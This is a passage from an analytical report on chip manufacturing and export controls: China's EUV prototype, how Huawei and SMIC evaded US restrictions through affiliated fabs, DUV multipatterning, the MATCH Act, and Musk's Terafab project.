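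A careful observer could have concluded from all this that China was working hard on EUV. It would have been much harder to learn that a machine existed, where it was or how well it worked. Reuters got that information from insiders. Its account does not use satellite images or electricity records, which probably could not have helped much. Shenzhen is a huge city full of electronics companies, and a guarded laboratory there does not require conspicuous excavation like Fordow's.

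The number of people involved makes a leak likely sooner or later. Thousands of engineers worked on the wider effort, although only some of them knew about the prototype. The ASML veterans also had former colleagues abroad who might wonder where they had gone. False names and separate teams limited what each person could reveal, but a few people still knew enough to describe the whole project.

### The search for a smuggled machine

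In spring 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. Bloomberg reported this in June in an article that also ran in Hindustan Times as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned*. ASML replied with the Washington document, which counts every machine and places none in China.

Senior American officials told Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could go into one. They refused to show the evidence because they considered it too sensitive, and would not say whether they had evidence of a complete machine. ASML denied ever shipping an EUV machine, or any part specially designed for one, to China.

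ASML has a strong interest in being believed. China provides about a third of its revenue, and its chief financial officer estimates that a full ban on servicing machines there would cost it 14 to 15% of its sales, IO+ reports. But its claim about complete machines is easy to check, because the 340 machines belong to a small number of companies and laboratories, mostly in countries friendly to the United States, and inspectors could visit them all. The Dutch government was not investigating the allegation in July 2026, according to *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times.

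Parts are much harder to track than whole machines. Remote monitoring shows when a working scanner goes offline, but it can't detect a mirror or a pump in a crate. Many of the experts the Economist consulted thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China, but some thought components might have, through ASML's suppliers or other third parties, which would fit with what Reuters learned about the prototype. Others suspected that the Americans were really worried about DUV equipment, most of which ASML can sell to China legally.

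A smuggled scanner would probably be more useful to copy than to make chips with. Without ASML's engineers and spare parts, it would be hard to keep running, and a single breakdown could stop production. But studying it would still save the Shenzhen team a lot of guesswork.

### How far the prototype is from production

Some people see the prototype as proof that export controls have failed. One China watcher quoted in Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025) called it a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities. The Al Habtoor Research Centre argues that it disproves the assumption that the complexity of EUV would hold China back indefinitely. Both have a point, because the controls stopped ASML from selling machines but didn't stop its former employees from moving or its old parts from being resold. Jeff Koch, an analyst and former ASML engineer, told Reuters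 that a Chinese machine was certainly feasible and that only the timing was in question. China also knows that the technology works, which ASML did not know when it started.

Others think that a prototype that hasn't made chips proves little. SoylentNews' *ASML denies it has ever shipped an EUV scanner to China*, reposted from Tom's Hardware, says it is impossible to build an EUV scanner from spare parts or by copying its components. That claim is too strong if Reuters is right that the team has built a machine that produces EUV light. But producing light is only the first requirement. Koch would consider the machine meaningful progress if its light source were powerful and reliable enough and did not cause too much contamination. The team has also struggled to obtain optics as good as Zeiss's.

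No figures on the Shenzhen machine's power are public, but a Chinese company has published some for its own light source. In October 2026 Langdao Silex, founded by former members of a Tsinghua University laboratory, exhibited a prototype that it said could run for more than 100 hours and had 90% Chinese components. Its output was just over 15 watts, while a commercial scanner needs about 500. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes that the company seems to measure the power at the plasma, while ASML measures it further along, after some of the light has been lost, which would make the real gap even larger.

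ASML's history gives a rough idea of how long it takes to close such a gap. Its demonstration machines had sources of about 10 watts in 2007, and its early commercial models had sources of up to 11 watts in 2012. The first commercial chips made with EUV appeared in 2019. At the same pace, a 15-watt source in 2026 would lead to commercial chips between 2033 and 2038. A company following ASML should need less time than ASML did, and the Shenzhen team may already have a better source than Langdao's.

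The published forecasts cover a wide range:

| Who made the forecast | What they expect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese government (its target) | The prototype makes working chips | 2028 |
| People close to the project | The prototype makes working chips | 2030 |
| Langdao Silex | Its light source is ready for sale | 2029 to 2031 |
| Most industry experts, according to the Economist | China has a fully functional EUV machine | Perhaps around 2036 |
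| Experts interviewed by Jo | China has a commercially viable EUV machine | Probably after 2036 |

The last row comes from *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026). Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, told Jo that China might be publicising prototypes to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. Another Korean professor, Kim Hyung-joon, suggested that state-funded researchers need to show results. These explanations make sense for a product at a trade fair, but not for the Shenzhen machine, which the government tried to keep secret.

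The forecasts also differ partly because they are about different events. A laboratory machine could make a few working chips in 2030 and still be years away from running day and night in a fab. ASML had a working prototype in 2001, 18 years before the first commercial chips. If China took half as long, counting from early 2025, it would have commercial chips in 2034. Most experts consider 2028 unrealistic even for the first working chips, but they also told the Economist that China was progressing faster than they had expected.

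A government might start making chips with a scanner too slow to be commercially viable. A 50-watt source takes ten times as long as a 500-watt source to expose a layer to the same amount of light. The fab would therefore need about ten times as many scanners for the same output, which would make it much larger and harder to hide.

### One machine in a laboratory, or a fleet in a fab

The Shenzhen team hid one machine that did not have to work well. It could run for an hour and then stop for a week of repairs, because no customers were waiting for chips. The team needed only one set of parts, so it could use whatever it found at auctions.

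A full-size fab needs many scanners that work almost all the time. Ten machines like ASML's would contain more than a million parts, including about a hundred precision mirrors. Second-hand dealers could not reliably supply so many parts. Since a mirror can take months to make, China would also need its own equivalent of Zeiss, with a factory, specialists and suppliers. ASML has more than 44,000 employees and 5,100 suppliers to build and maintain its EUV machines and its other products. A Chinese programme could be far smaller, but it would still need an industry to support it, and engineers would have to visit the fab regularly to keep the machines running.

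The fab would add its own staff, and the thousand other machines would bring more suppliers and repair crews. Its chips would also be evidence, because specialists can often tell how a fab made a chip by examining it under an electron microscope. A government could keep the chips inside guarded data centres, but then it could not sell them to help pay for the fab.

ASML's count of its EUV scanners is a good safeguard against a secret fab that uses stolen machines. Ten missing scanners would be 3% of all those ever made, and their owners would notice. But the count doesn't include scanners that China makes for itself. If the Shenzhen project succeeds, foreign governments will lose their simplest check on where leading-edge fabs can exist and will have to look for the Chinese companies that make the mirrors, lasers and stages.

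## Huawei, SMIC and fabs under other companies' names

While the team in Shenzhen was building its EUV prototype, other Chinese companies were already making AI chips on older DUV machines, most of which they had bought legally. Huawei designs the best known of these chips, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, makes them. Both are on the Entity List, the US list of organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

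The fabs stand in industrial districts where anyone can photograph them. Outsiders had much more trouble finding out who controlled each fab and what it made, and in the meantime the fabs received billions of dollars' worth of foreign machines.

### What the Entity List left open

US export controls gave Huawei a strong reason to want its own fabs. The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could still make chips that Huawei designed. According to *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, the department needed two more rules in 2020 to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips that relied on American technology. Huawei stockpiled chips in the meantime, but its revenue still fell 28.5% in 2021. It sold 240 million phones in 2019, but early in 2023 it hoped to sell only 30 million that year.

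The department added SMIC in December 2020 on looser terms. It would refuse licences by default only for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm and below. Very few machines fit that description, because fabs can sometimes reuse more than 90% of their equipment when they move between 14 nm and 10 nm. From November 2020 to April 2021, the department approved 188 licences worth nearly $42 billion for SMIC's suppliers. CSIS concludes that EUV machines, which American companies do not sell, were almost the only items the listing definitely blocked.

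In October 2022 the department restricted equipment for any fab in China that makes advanced chips, whoever owns it. Whether many sales were legal now depended on how the buyer would use the machine, and the seller often had little evidence of that beyond the buyer's word.

### A warning and then a phone

In 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, warned that Huawei was building secret fabs across China. According to TRT World, the association said Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants and was building three more. The state was providing an estimated $30 billion. The association also said Huawei was using other companies' names, which could let it buy American machines indirectly.

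The association's members compete with Huawei, so they had an interest in tougher rules. But Huawei soon gave outsiders reason to take the warning seriously by launching a phone with a 7 nm processor made by SMIC. The launch came on 29 August 2023, during a visit to China by the US commerce secretary. American rules were meant to keep both companies from getting past 10 nm.

CSIS's industry sources said that all Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10% of the types of advanced equipment a 7 nm fab needs. SMIC must therefore have used American machines, though not necessarily illegally. SMIC had also been selling simpler 7 nm chips for cryptocurrency mining since July 2022 at the latest. People could learn all this without finding a hidden production line because the chips were on sale.

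### Neighbours and a bridge

A year later, *Fab Whack-A-Mole* gave the most detailed public account of the methods. Patel, Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis, looked at who owned Chinese fabs and where the buildings stood.

Their clearest example is a pair of SMIC buildings connected by a bridge. An automated overhead track can carry wafers across the bridge, so the two clean rooms can effectively operate as one, but American regulators treated them as separate. One building was on the Entity List and made advanced chips, while the other officially made older chips and could import many machines that the first could not.

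The bridge made evasion easy. SMIC could send a wafer next door for some steps and bring it back without moving a machine or falsifying a delivery address. Patel and colleagues have no direct evidence that restricted wafers crossed the bridge, but they find it hard to believe that none did. It is difficult to think of another reason to build an automated wafer track between two clean rooms.

Huawei's network seems to have used a similar arrangement without the bridge. Patel and colleagues used satellite images to identify a clean room that Pengjin High-Tech, a gallium nitride chip start-up, was building across the street from PXW, an advanced chipmaker on the Entity List. Pengjin was not on the list, and neither was Shenzhen Pensun, which was building a fab next to one of SMIC's. The consultants also link Huawei to Swaysure, a memory company, and to makers of materials, optics and chipmaking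 equipment.

A buyer could also have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them to any fab, not just a neighbouring one. American toolmakers helped buyers by supplying some equipment from factories in Malaysia and Singapore, which the rules treated more leniently. The 2022 controls covered a process used by the memory company CXMT, but in 2023 regulators adopted a new method of calculation that put it just outside them, and CXMT renamed the process from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

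Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer, with more than half of the equipment coming from American companies. The figure is uncertain because the consultants argue for stricter controls and had to estimate spending across companies that conceal their connections, though even half as much would be a lot for a blacklisted company.

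### The Guanlan sites

In 2025 the Financial Times published satellite images of three factories in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, Huawei's home city. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* summarises the investigation. Construction began in 2022, and the buildings went up quickly in the same distinctive style. People familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Huawei was behind all three and operated one itself, to make 7 nm phone processors and Ascend AI chips.

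The images showed the size of the buildings and how fast the work had gone, and the matching architecture suggested a common owner. The images could not show who that owner was or what the fab would make, so reporters relied on human sources for that, as they did with the EUV prototype. Earlier satellite images had presumably shown the same construction for three years without anyone outside learning from them that it was Huawei's.

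American regulators had acted on parts of the network by then. The Commerce Department listed PXW in December 2022. In December 2024 it added about 140 more organisations, including Pensun and Swaysure, and told exporters to be suspicious of orders for a building physically connected to an advanced fab. It also brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under American rules, but exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls.

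The December 2024 listings came more than two years after construction began at Guanlan, which was enough time to order most of a fab's machines. A listing also can't recover equipment a company already has. Patel and colleagues liken the approach to whack-a-mole, because a company can set up a new entity faster than a regulator can list it.

### The chips that TSMC made

Huawei also obtained advanced chips without using a Chinese fab. Patel and colleagues report that it got thousands of wafers from TSMC through Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, and Sophgo, a chip designer connected to Bitmain. Officially, TSMC was making a chip for a customer it was allowed to supply.

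The scheme became known in October 2024, when the analysis company TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend processor and found a die (a single chip cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. TSMC notified the US government and stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any business relationship with Huawei. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued the rule on checking foundries' customers.

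The new rule could not recover the dies Huawei already had. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 Ascend-class accelerators in 2025, and the American Enterprise Institute says most of them used dies from a stockpile of TSMC wafers. TSMC's fabs are among the most closely watched in the world, yet they were more useful to Huawei's AI business in 2025 than Huawei's own secretive network of fabs. This strongly supports Branwen's view that cheats prefer to use existing factories.

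### How SMIC prints lines that are too fine for its machines

SMIC's best DUV machines put a film of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which lets them print finer patterns. Engineers call this immersion lithography. The smallest distance between the centres of neighbouring lines, known as the pitch, is roughly

pitch = 2 × k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture.

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and is 1.35 for an immersion machine. The factor k depends on the process and is rarely below about 0.28 in production. With 193 nm light, the smallest pitch is therefore about 80 nm (2 × 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35).

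The finest wiring in Huawei's Kirin 9030, a phone processor launched in late 2025, has a pitch of 32.5 nm. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut open one of the processors and used electron microscope images to work out how SMIC probably made it.

SMIC starts by printing a row of ridges far enough apart for the machine to handle. It covers them with a thin film, then etches the film away from the flat surfaces, leaving only a narrow wall on each side of every ridge. Removing the ridges leaves two walls in place of each one, at half the original pitch. SMIC can then repeat the process with these walls as the ridges, halving the pitch again. Ahmad and Wagner think it makes the chip's transistors this way, starting with lines 128 nm apart and finishing with lines 32 nm apart.

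This produces long parallel lines, but a circuit needs gaps in them, so SMIC has to print further patterns to cut the lines, each carefully aligned with the existing pattern. The method therefore requires extra passes through the lithography machine and much more deposition and etching.

According to the American Enterprise Institute, a 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV fab has to repeat about a dozen of the most critical steps two to four times. The institute estimates that each wafer needs 1.5 to 2 times as many hours on the immersion machines as it would at TSMC with EUV.

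Low yield is probably a bigger problem for SMIC than lost time. Industry insiders put its yield on advanced chips at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. SMIC's 5 nm process may yield as little as 20% and cost 40 to 50% more than TSMC's. If that extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working 5 nm chip would cost SMIC almost six times what it costs TSMC.

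Those figures would ruin an ordinary foundry. But in Kwang and Lee's *Can China's chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*, Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint says the Chinese state can keep paying without worrying about a return.

### How far DUV can go

SMIC calls the Kirin 9030's process N+3. It is the third generation of its 7 nm technology.

| Process | Status | Transistors per mm² |
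|---|---|---|
| TSMC N6 | An older TSMC process | 108 million |
| SMIC N+3 | In Huawei phones since late 2025 | 113 million |
| SMIC N+4 | Theoretical | 138 million, similar to TSMC's 5 nm process |
| SMIC N+5 | Theoretical | 164 million |

Ahmad and Wagner made the estimates for N+4 and N+5. They consider each change SMIC would need plausible on its own, but expect the difficulties to add up. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* finds N+3 significantly less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm processes, so calling it "5 nm-class" is generous.

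A chip's performance and efficiency also depend on more than its transistor density. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more work than the Kirin's fastest core while using 1 watt, compared with the Kirin core's 4.5. Much of that gap comes from Huawei's designs rather than SMIC's process. China can partly make up for inefficient AI chips by using more electricity, which Patel and colleagues say it has in abundance.

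Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack chips. Its LogicFolding technique splits a circuit between two or more layers of silicon, which shortens the wires and fits more transistors into the same footprint. In Jacobs's *Huawei says it can build 1.4nm chips without ASML's most advanced machines*, Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, calls the approach "feasible and affordable". Huawei aims to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. TechSoda's *Huawei Discloses Mass-Production Test Data and Roadmaps in "Tau Law V2" Paper* reports that Huawei planned to use stacking in a phone processor in autumn 2026, and that laboratory samples had reached 3.39 GHz, compared with 2.75 GHz for the Kirin 9030.

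Huawei's 2031 target of 295 million transistors per square millimetre is less impressive than it sounds, because Huawei counts the transistors in every layer but the area of only one. Ahmad and Wagner applied the same method to a stacked AMD chip due in 2026 and got 460 million. Closely packed layers also trap heat, especially in AI chips that run at high load all day. Two layers also need twice as much silicon as one, so stacking doesn't help a country that is short of advanced wafers.

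### What China made in late 2026

China was short of advanced chips throughout 2026. In February, Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) put the country's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. The plan was to raise that to 100,000 within one or two years and add another 500,000 of capacity by 2030. Several chipmakers linked to Huawei were part of the plan.

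By comparison, the four big American AI chip designers used about 33,000 wafers a month in 2025, on better processes with higher yields. Huawei's target for 2026 was 1.6 million logic dies. About 80 dies the size of an Ascend processor fit on a wafer, so with a 40% yield Huawei would need 50,000 wafers a year, or a little over 4,000 a month. That is about a fifth of the reported national output, but Huawei also needs wafers for its phones, and other chipmakers compete for the same capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe manufacturing as a more immediate limit on Chinese AI chips than design.

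In August, SMIC was still the only Chinese foundry making 7 nm-class processors in volume, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its fabs were running at 93.7% of capacity. Its third-quarter revenue was a record $3.19 billion, and its profit more than doubled from a year earlier, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Some of that success comes from the export controls, which have left Chinese customers with few other suppliers.

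SMIC may soon not be the only Chinese company that can make advanced chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that it is licensing its two newest processes to its rival Hua Hong, on the Chinese government's orders. Once several companies know how to make these chips, a rule aimed only at SMIC will achieve less.

China had enough lithography machines to raise this low output, so the limit in 2026 was probably other equipment and the skill to run the process well. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines worldwide in 2024, and the American Enterprise Institute estimates that China bought about 90 of them. Each can in theory perform 2.4 million wafer exposures a year. If a 7 nm wafer needs about 100 exposures, those 90 machines could process over 2 million wafers a year, or about 180,000 a month. Real machines stop for maintenance, and most of China's make older chips or memory, but one year's purchases could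 still print several times the country's reported output.

### Chinese-made DUV machines

China has also started making immersion machines. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* identifies the producer as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group, which planned to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. China was buying about 90 a year from ASML.

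Aishengna shows how little a company register can reveal. It was founded in August 2023 with 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) of capital, has no website and has published nothing about its operations. Its only two shareholders are state-owned, but it shares an address with Yuliangsheng, a start-up affiliated with the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier, and has taken on engineers from Yuliangsheng. *Huawei orchestrates China's DUV lithography push to cut reliance on ASML* (Li, 2026) describes Huawei as a central organiser of the domestic equipment industry, backing suppliers and connecting them with chipmakers such as SMIC.

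SMIC has been testing Yuliangsheng's machine since September 2025 and hopes to use it in production from 2027. Tom's Hardware reports that it prints 28 nm features in one exposure and could reach 7 nm with several exposures. Nobody has published its speed or how accurately it aligns successive layers. Accurate alignment is essential when a fab prints one layer in several exposures.

The bank UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in high volume within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, gives a date of 2038 for a viable domestic machine for 7 nm chips. Both forecasts can be right, since a machine good enough for 28 nm chips may be of little use at 7 nm. James also notes that Chinese suppliers have under 1%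 of the market for the photoresist that immersion machines use.

### The controls now

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan informally agreed in January 2023 to restrict sales of advanced lithography equipment to China, but their rules still differ.

| Country | New equipment | Servicing in advanced Chinese fabs |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Restricts advanced tools for all of China, and more tools for listed companies and advanced fabs | Prohibited |
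| Netherlands | Bans EUV and requires licences for immersion DUV, but allows some older models for older chips | Allowed |
| Japan | Requires licences for a range of chipmaking equipment | Allowed |

The biggest difference between the rules for American and foreign toolmakers is in servicing. The American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are not allowed to maintain machines in advanced Chinese fabs or supply parts for them. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron are allowed to do both, even in fabs known to make advanced chips. As of mid-2026, Washington had last substantially updated its equipment rules in December 2024.

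ASML's NXT:1980i is the most important of the machines that Dutch officials still allow. In ChinaTalk's interview *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft says it is good enough to make 7 nm processors and some of the memory that Huawei's AI chips need. The Foundation for American Innovation (2025) testified to Congress that Chinese buyers obtain the machine for older chips, then stockpile it or move it to more advanced lines.

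Commerce Department officials still have to assess each subsidiary of a company on the Entity List separately, as Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* explains. In 2025 the department issued a rule that would have automatically covered companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but President Trump agreed to suspend it for a year, as Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* recounts. Even that rule might not have covered much of Huawei's network, because a company like Aishengna belongs to the state on paper, whatever its ties to Huawei.

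The MATCH Act would stop sales of immersion DUV machines to anyone in China. It also names five Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei, whose fabs and affiliates would lose servicing and parts as well. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China’s Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that a main purpose of the bill is to stop companies from buying machines for an old fab and then moving them to a new one.

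The bill is now close to becoming law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December 2026 the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add the measure to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The next day the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the measure unnecessary and promised to write to Congress, according to VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ*.

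### Whether to tighten them

The best quantitative case for the bill comes from Brown's team, which estimated how many AI chips China could make if lithography were its only limit. With the lithography machines it already has, China could reach only about a tenth of American production through 2035, even if it used all of them for AI chips. If it keeps importing about 90 machines a year, it could nearly match American production within ten years in some scenarios. These are upper limits rather than forecasts, because they assume that China solves all its other equipment problems. But they suggest that the next few hundred machines matter more than the ones already delivered.

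The American Enterprise Institute wants regulators to judge a machine by what it can do and ignore what the buyer says it is for. A false statement about a fab's purpose would then no longer help the buyer. Patel and colleagues similarly say regulators should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable and assume that nobody can control a machine's use once it is in the country.

Opponents point out that most DUV machines make ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics, and it could not expand that production without new machines. The toolmakers would also lose revenue that funds their research. China accounted for 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that the company could lose up to $9 billion in sales.

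Patel and colleagues dismissed such worries in 2024 because American toolmakers had just had two of their best years ever, despite the controls. But they also say the companies' profit margins rose mainly because of Chinese customers, who were rushing to buy before the rules tightened. A ban that worked would end those sales, so the two good years are weaker evidence than they seem.

A ban might also speed up China's own toolmakers, whose share of the Chinese market has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. A lithography veteran who writes as Lithos Graphein expects that if ASML had to stop servicing its machines in China, Aishengna would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart. The ban would also come late for CXMT and another memory maker, YMTC, which already have enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, according to IO+.

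Stopping ASML's new sales to China seems easier to defend than stopping its maintenance there. China would need many years to replace ASML's deliveries. A servicing ban would hurt existing fabs sooner, but it would also let China study hundreds of machines without ASML staff present.

### Whether location mattered

Hiding the locations of their fabs would have gained Huawei and SMIC almost nothing and would probably have hurt them. A fab that officially doesn't exist can't order machines from Applied Materials or have ASML's engineers visit. Pengjin could do business with foreign suppliers because it was a registered company with a real building, and its address across the street from PXW was an advantage.

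The location of individual machines mattered more. A lithography machine that is in a warehouse, or has moved from an old fab to a new one, is much harder to track than a building. Foreign governments also still have some influence over the machines, because the machines need parts and specialists.

The disguise worked partly because American officials were judging Chinese fabs from abroad, mostly from documents. It would have been much less useful against inspectors who could cross the bridge between SMIC's two buildings and check which wafers were on the track.

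## Terafab and the small-fab start-ups

Huawei's network could draw on an estimated $30 billion of state money, but private builders usually have no such backer. The richest of them, Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wants to build the largest chip plant in the world. At the other extreme, Sam Zeloof made working chips in a garage as a teenager. Both worked openly, and both ran into limits that a secret private builder would also face.

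### Terafab so far

Musk announced Terafab in March 2026 as a joint venture between Tesla and SpaceX, with a reported price of $20 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk unveils $20 billion ‘TeraFab’ chip project*, one building in Austin, Texas, would make processors, memory and lithography masks, and package and test the chips. Engineers could test a chip, correct its masks and try again without sending wafers to another site. The long-term goal is to make enough chips each year to use a terawatt of power, about 50 times Musk's estimate of the world's current yearly output of AI chips.

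The project now has two sites. A research fab at Tesla's Austin plant should cost roughly $3 billion and make a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026). The main plant is in rural Grimes County. *Everything’s bigger in Texas* (Hong, 2026) reports a $16.8 billion first phase with 3,000 jobs, and an eventual floor area of 100 million square feet (9.3 million m²), more than five times that of today's largest building. SpaceX's planning documents put the cost at $55 billion initially and up to $119 billion with expansions.

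Work on the main site has barely begun. The first phase was the largest non-residential building project to start in the United States in October, according to industry data cited in Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). But its construction permits were still advancing in early December, as Graves reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* (2026).

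Musk told investors on 20 October that he hoped Terafab would reach volume production in the third quarter of 2028, with "big error bars", according to The Standard's *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab targets 2028 for volume chip production, Musk says*. The research fab should produce its first test chip, a simple memory circuit, in May or June 2027. TSMC's first Arizona fab took about three and a half years from the start of construction to volume production. At that pace, Terafab would reach volume production in spring 2030, and TSMC already had experience building many fabs.

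Intel joined the project in April and plans to contribute its 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO confirms direct talks with Elon Musk about TeraFab*. Electrek's *Tesla won't really build its own chip fab* (2026) concluded that Intel would do the real work. Musk has since insisted that Terafab will build and run the plant itself, though TSMC might lease part of it. The companies have not explained how they will divide the work. Intel would bring experience with ASML's newest EUV machines, which it already uses in volume production, as ASML (2026) announced in September.

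### What a terawatt of chips would take

The research firm Bernstein estimated that the full goal would require 142 to 358 fabs, producing 25 million processor wafers and 16 million memory wafers a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Elon Musk's TeraFab*. Bernstein converted a terawatt into racks of Nvidia equipment, the racks into chips, and the chips into wafers. TSMC shipped the equivalent of 15 million wafers in 2025, its best year.

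Bernstein assumed that each fab starts 50,000 wafers a month. Making 41 million wafers a year would then take only 68 fabs, so the estimate must also depend heavily on other assumptions, such as yields. Tom's Hardware redid the calculation with 20,000 wafers a month for a logic fab and 150,000 for a memory fab. With yields of 80% for processors and 70% for memory, this comes to roughly 130 logic fabs and a dozen memory fabs, close to the bottom of Bernstein's range. The logic fabs alone would cost nearly $4 trillion.

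Terafab's plan for the next few years is much smaller. It has told equipment suppliers that it wants to process a million wafers a month by 2032, including 300,000 logic wafers, according to a Nikkei report relayed by *Илон Маск может купить 100 передовых литографов ASML для своего мегазавода Terafab* (2026). By Bernstein's figures, those 300,000 are about a seventh of the logic wafers needed for a terawatt. They are also nine times what the four big American AI chip designers used in 2025. Producing them would take 15 ordinary logic fabs costing around $450 billion in total, while $119 billion would pay for about four.

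Even Musk's companies would struggle to find that much money. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, enough to build two or three fabs if it spent none of the money on rockets. It lost $541 million in its first quarter as a public company. Raising money also creates records, since a listed company has to report large investments to its shareholders. Terafab has also filed eight applications for local tax breaks.

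### Machines, materials and people

Terafab has told ASML that it may need up to 100 EUV machines by 2030, costing about $40 billion. That many machines is two years of ASML's output at the 2025 rate. For the full terawatt, Tom's Hardware calculates that the logic fabs would need 12,600 lithography machines of various kinds, or 70 years of ASML's production of advanced scanners.

Reports differ on how much of this demand ASML has planned for. Its chief financial officer said in July that its expansion plans for 2027 and 2028 took Terafab into account, according to Reuters' *ASML financial guidance includes Terafab plans, CFO says*. TecnoAndroid's *Terafab valuta 100 macchine EUV da ASML* reports that ASML had included almost none of the 100 machines in its forecasts. Both reports could be right if most of the machines are due after 2028. The first machine should reach the research fab in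 mid-2027 and may sit idle until the building is finished, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's Terafab will reportedly receive its first EUV tool from ASML*.

Terafab's suppliers knew its planned capacity six years ahead because they needed the figures to prepare for the orders, and the figures soon reached the press. A secret builder would have to have the same conversations with its suppliers.

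Making everything under one roof would not end Terafab's dependence on suppliers either. Hsiao points out in *Can Elon Musk's Terafab turn chip independence into reality* that Terafab would still buy wafers and chemicals from specialist companies around the world. Tom's Hardware expects very pure materials to be hard to get at Terafab's full scale, but easier to get than scanners.

Skilled people may be harder to find than either. Electrek notes that running a leading-edge fab takes dozens of kinds of specialists that Tesla has never employed. TSMC's first Arizona fab has about 3,000 employees. Even if later fabs needed only half as many, 150 of them would require 225,000 people, almost three times TSMC's workforce at the end of 2024.

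Experience also takes time to acquire. Tom's Hardware estimates that developing a leading-edge process takes at least five years. A company can license the transistor design, but it must still do the long work of making hundreds of steps function together. *Terafab is bullshit*, by damnang2, an anonymous chip engineer who has worked on yields at Samsung, uses Intel as a warning. Intel has been making chips for over 50 years, but when it began volume production on its 18A process in October 2025, it did not expect profitable yields until late 2026. The engineer also doubts that logic and memory can share a clean room, because they use different metals that could contaminate each other. Samsung makes both, but in separate fabs.

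The same engineer suspects that Musk mainly wants a stronger position in negotiations with TSMC and Samsung. Tesla badly missed its 2022 target for making its own batteries, but the attempt gave it more leverage over its battery suppliers. If Musk wants similar leverage over chipmakers, a few fabs built with Intel's help could be enough. A secret fab would give its builder no such leverage, because suppliers would not know it existed.

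### The cheeseburger and the cigar

In January 2026 Musk said that the industry was building clean rooms wrong and bet that Tesla would have a 2 nm fab where he could "eat a cheeseburger and smoke a cigar" (Leong, *Musk Says Tesla Will Build A 2nm Dirty Fab*, 2026). He reasons that the air in the room hardly matters if the wafers stay sealed in containers of pure nitrogen.

Fabs already do much of this with sealed wafer pods and clean enclosures on the machines. The enclosures are kept at slightly higher pressure than the air outside, so leaks blow outwards. Many fabs also fill the pods with nitrogen. Entegris' *Yield advantages through maintaining and upgrading FOUP populations*, a paper from a company that makes the pods, says more advanced flushing with gas became necessary at 7 nm. Although Damnang2 objects that modern fabs run at ISO 1 to 2, the hall itself is often only ISO 5 or 6 when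 the wafers are in sealed pods. So Musk is partly arguing against a standard that fabs have already relaxed.

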